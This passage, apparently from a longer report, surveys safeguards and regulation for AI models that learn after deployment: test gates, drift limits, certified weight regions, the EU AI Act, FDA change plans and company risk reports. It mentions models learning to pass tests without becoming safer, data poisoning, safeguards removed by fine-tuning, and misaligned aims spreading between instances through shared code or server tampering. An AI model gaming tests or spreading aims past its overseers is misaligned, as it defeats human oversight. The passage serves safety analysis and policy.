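Chan suggests some checks that need fewer resources and might still work. One is a separate classifier that screens the model's answers during use. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. The shop could check that its assistant gives polite and angry customers the same refund rule, but an assistant that told everybody the same false rule would pass.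 Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they are probably not sufficient.

### Keeping the model close to the tested one

The most direct safeguard is a gate, a set of tests that every checkpoint must pass before it reaches users. Cursor had one for Composer, while OpenClaw-RL loaded new weights without testing them. A bad checkpoint can still pass a gate by chance, and repeated attempts make this more likely. A checkpoint that fails once in 1,000 answers on average has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer keeps adjusting the training and resubmitting, there is about an even chance that at least one of 14 equally bad checkpoints will pass.

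Tests can also become training data. A system that learns from every conversation learns from the testers' conversations too, and both Chan and the Oxford group warn that it may get better at passing tests without getting safer. A developer can prevent this direct learning by testing a separate copy and discarding the transcripts. But choosing among checkpoints by their test scores would still favor ones that happen to do well on those tests.

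#### Limits on drift

The Oxford group also proposes a limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version testers examined, with automatic retesting if it goes further. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Suppose the developer uses KL divergence, the measure of change from the earlier training formula. If the share of answers with the invented refund rule rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, that change contributes about 0.0036. If the share of answers that open with "Sure" rises from 50% to 60%, it contributes about 0.020, more than five times as much. Any limit loose enough to allow this harmless change would also allow the hundredfold rise in answers with the invented refund rule.

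A developer could instead set a limit on the rate of each behavior, such as refusals or false refunds. This works only for behaviors that somebody has thought to list, and the developer needs enough trials to measure each rate.

#### Logs of what the model learned

Detailed update logs would let investigators work out afterwards how a model's behavior changed. They would also help investigators determine whether a harmful act came from the original training, from learning in use, or from both, which the Oxford group expects to become harder. But a log of weight updates contains conversations and rewards, with no explicit record of what the model learned from them. In the subliminal learning experiments, someone reading the training data would have found only lists of numbers. Logs of what individual users taught a model would also be very sensitive. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*,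 an essay by Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025), raises the same privacy concern about monitoring each person's version of a model.

#### A stable part and a learning part

If safety training and new lessons occupied separate parts of a network, updates could leave the safety part unchanged. Chan compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of belief, which has rules of logic and basic values near the center and everyday beliefs at the edge, where experience changes them easily. She mentions some evidence that neural networks already learn a little like this, by adding shallow wrappers around existing abilities. But she also cites work suggesting that skills rest on a broad foundation and are hard to isolate.

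Freezing some weights doesn't freeze the behavior that depends on them, as the experiments with LoRA and Cortex add-ons showed. Separating the stable part from the part that learns is more convincing when the stable part is a different program, such as a classifier that checks every answer and never trains on user data. Even that classifier would need updating as the shop's real policies changed.

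The Oxford group would rather look inside the network. If researchers could identify the 50 or so internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates, perhaps before any change showed up in the answers. This might also catch fragile models like those of Bakman and colleagues, whose outputs did not reveal the flaw. But current methods for finding such features assume a model that doesn't change, so researchers could not be sure that a feature still did the same job a million updates later.

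#### A certified region for the weights

Mathematical guarantees would remove some of the need to retest. In Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, the method has three steps:

1. Choose a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an existing task.
2. Find a region around the current weights in which every possible setting meets that requirement.
3. After each training step, move any weight that has left the region back to its edge.

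For example, suppose a filter has two weights, 0.8 and −0.2, and refuses a certain request if their sum, now 0.6, is above zero. The region allows the first weight to range from 0.5 to 1.1 and the second from −0.45 to 0.05. The lowest possible sum is 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so the filter refuses that request at every point in the region. If a training update would lower the first weight to 0.3, the method sets it to 0.5 instead.

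The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data, so it would hold even if an attacker had chosen every example. Finding a large region is hard because the method has to compute the worst case through every layer of the network. These worst-case estimates become looser as networks get deeper, and the early layers of a deep network may end up with almost no room to change. If several tasks need protection, the weights must stay inside all of their regions at once, which leaves less room for learning.

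Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image-recognition tasks and on hate speech and sentiment classifiers. For the text tasks, they trained a single layer on top of frozen outputs from large language models. The certified models mostly matched models trained with ordinary methods, though some did slightly worse on the new task. None of the tests involved a model that writes its own answers.

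The certificate is also too coarse for rare failures, because it is based on a sample of test cases and needs a safety margin. With 3,000 cases and 95% confidence, the standard formula in the paper gives a margin of about 2.2 percentage points. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.5 million cases. The method could therefore guarantee that a model keeps most of an ability, but in practice it couldn't guarantee that a failure seen once in 100,000 answers stays that rare.

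### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest product rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. Two provisions deal directly with systems that continue to learn after release.

Article 15(4) requires providers to design such systems to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any of these feedback loops that arise. Suppose a hiring system learns from the records of people the company hired. If it wrongly ranks graduates of one college low, the company hires few of them, and the system gets almost no evidence that it was wrong. The article covers this kind of loop well, but it is less clear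 that "biased" would cover a habit like the invented refund rule, which treats all customers alike.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification." Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX (2024), gives the same exception and describes this learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions.

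A provider can decide in advance which data the system will learn from, how often, and how far its accuracy may fall, but it can't list what users will teach the system. A plan that specified only "learning from user feedback" would cover nearly anything, while a precise plan would force frequent reassessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. The paper counts routine retraining as a gray area. In one example, an employer retrains its hiring system on the last twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, but the system's performance shifts slightly across demographic groups.

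In another of Schnurr's examples, an approved change to one system can cause harm through another. A hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system sets tighter alarm limits for patients whom the first has rated high-risk. Under an approved plan, the first system's maker recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system was tested with the old ratings, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. This can happen without either system undergoing a substantial modification.

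Neither provision has had much practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation doesn't list the section that contains Article 43 among those postponed, but there is little to check in a conformity assessment until the requirements apply.

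Systems on the market before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. If a system changes every night, a court might have to decide whether its learning counts as a design change. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification.

Providers must also monitor how their systems perform after release. According to recital 155 on AI Act Explorer, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to "learn." This requirement fits online learning better than any other part of the Act because it allows for differences between the system tested and the one in use.

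### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software before sale and traditionally required a new submission for significant changes. Under a December 2022 law, a maker can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the software. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. The maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new submission.

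A plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might permit retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the updated version finds at least as many strokes on a fixed set of test scans. Using the software to detect tumors would be outside the plan. In its guidance, the FDA also asks makers to specify whether updates will be automatic and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals or patients. The latter distinction is roughly that between shared and personal weights.

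Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present their certified regions as a way to meet the FDA's demand that makers show in advance that planned updates are safe. This approach makes sense for a narrow device, because doctors can eventually confirm whether a patient had a stroke. A similar plan for a chatbot would first require deciding what counts as a correct answer to everything people might ask it.

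### Rules for general-purpose models

Schnurr explains that the AI Act's test for substantial modification fits general-purpose systems poorly. The test compares a changed system with the version that passed an assessment for a particular purpose, and a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such version. A company that turns the chatbot into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the purpose, even if it hasn't changed the weights.

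Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Small live updates would take a long time to reach that level, even if regulators added them all together. If the original training took 10^25 operations and each update took 10^21, a company updating every five hours would need almost two years.

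Computing power is also a poor guide to changes in safety, since Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with very little training. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use will weaken any rule that relies on computing power to estimate what a model can do, because a model could gain dangerous abilities from how a particular customer uses it. If every user's model develops differently, regulators would have at least one model per user to oversee.

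He also expects disputes over who is liable. In his example, a developer makes sure that its model doesn't discriminate by race, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and is the least able of the three to detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the weights. Online learning on shared weights would leave the developer in control of the model and its updates, which would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but it would also expose many more people to each mistake.

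Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, write in *Position* that a previously safe model could drift into unsafe behavior through data poisoning or by accidentally losing its safety training. They suggest monitoring after release as one remedy but add that much will depend on how developers implement continual learning.

### Company reports on risks after release

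AI companies publish risk reports or system cards for their major models. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a 2026 post from an AI safety organization, examined whether these documents address the risk that a model with mostly benign aims could develop dangerous ones while in use. Only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos did. The post found no such discussion in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 card, xAI's Grok 4.1 card, or Meta's report on Muse Spark, although Meta assessed the overall risk of losing control. Companies have released newer models since.

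A test before release could miss this kind of failure because it may be very rare and occur only in real work, for example when an agent has an ambitious task and access to a lot of computing power. One instance might then pass the behavior to others through shared code or text on the internet, or by tampering with the servers that run the model. None of these routes requires changing the model's weights. Redwood Research mentions online training as another route that may open up later.

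Its main real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period in 2025 called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This is weak evidence about learning in the weights, because xAI blamed a change in the bot's instructions that had made it echo users' posts. The episode may be more like Tay echoing its users than like a model that had learned something.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with Anthropic's assessment of Mythos but objects that Anthropic's overall conclusions on risk never refer back to that assessment. It recommends that Anthropic treat the spread of aims between instances as a separate risk and discuss whether a model's aims stay stable during use. Anthropic's main reassurance is that Mythos isn't good enough at secret planning to spread aims unnoticed. That argument would not apply to a system that learns from its users, because training can spread a habit that no instance planned to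 pass on.
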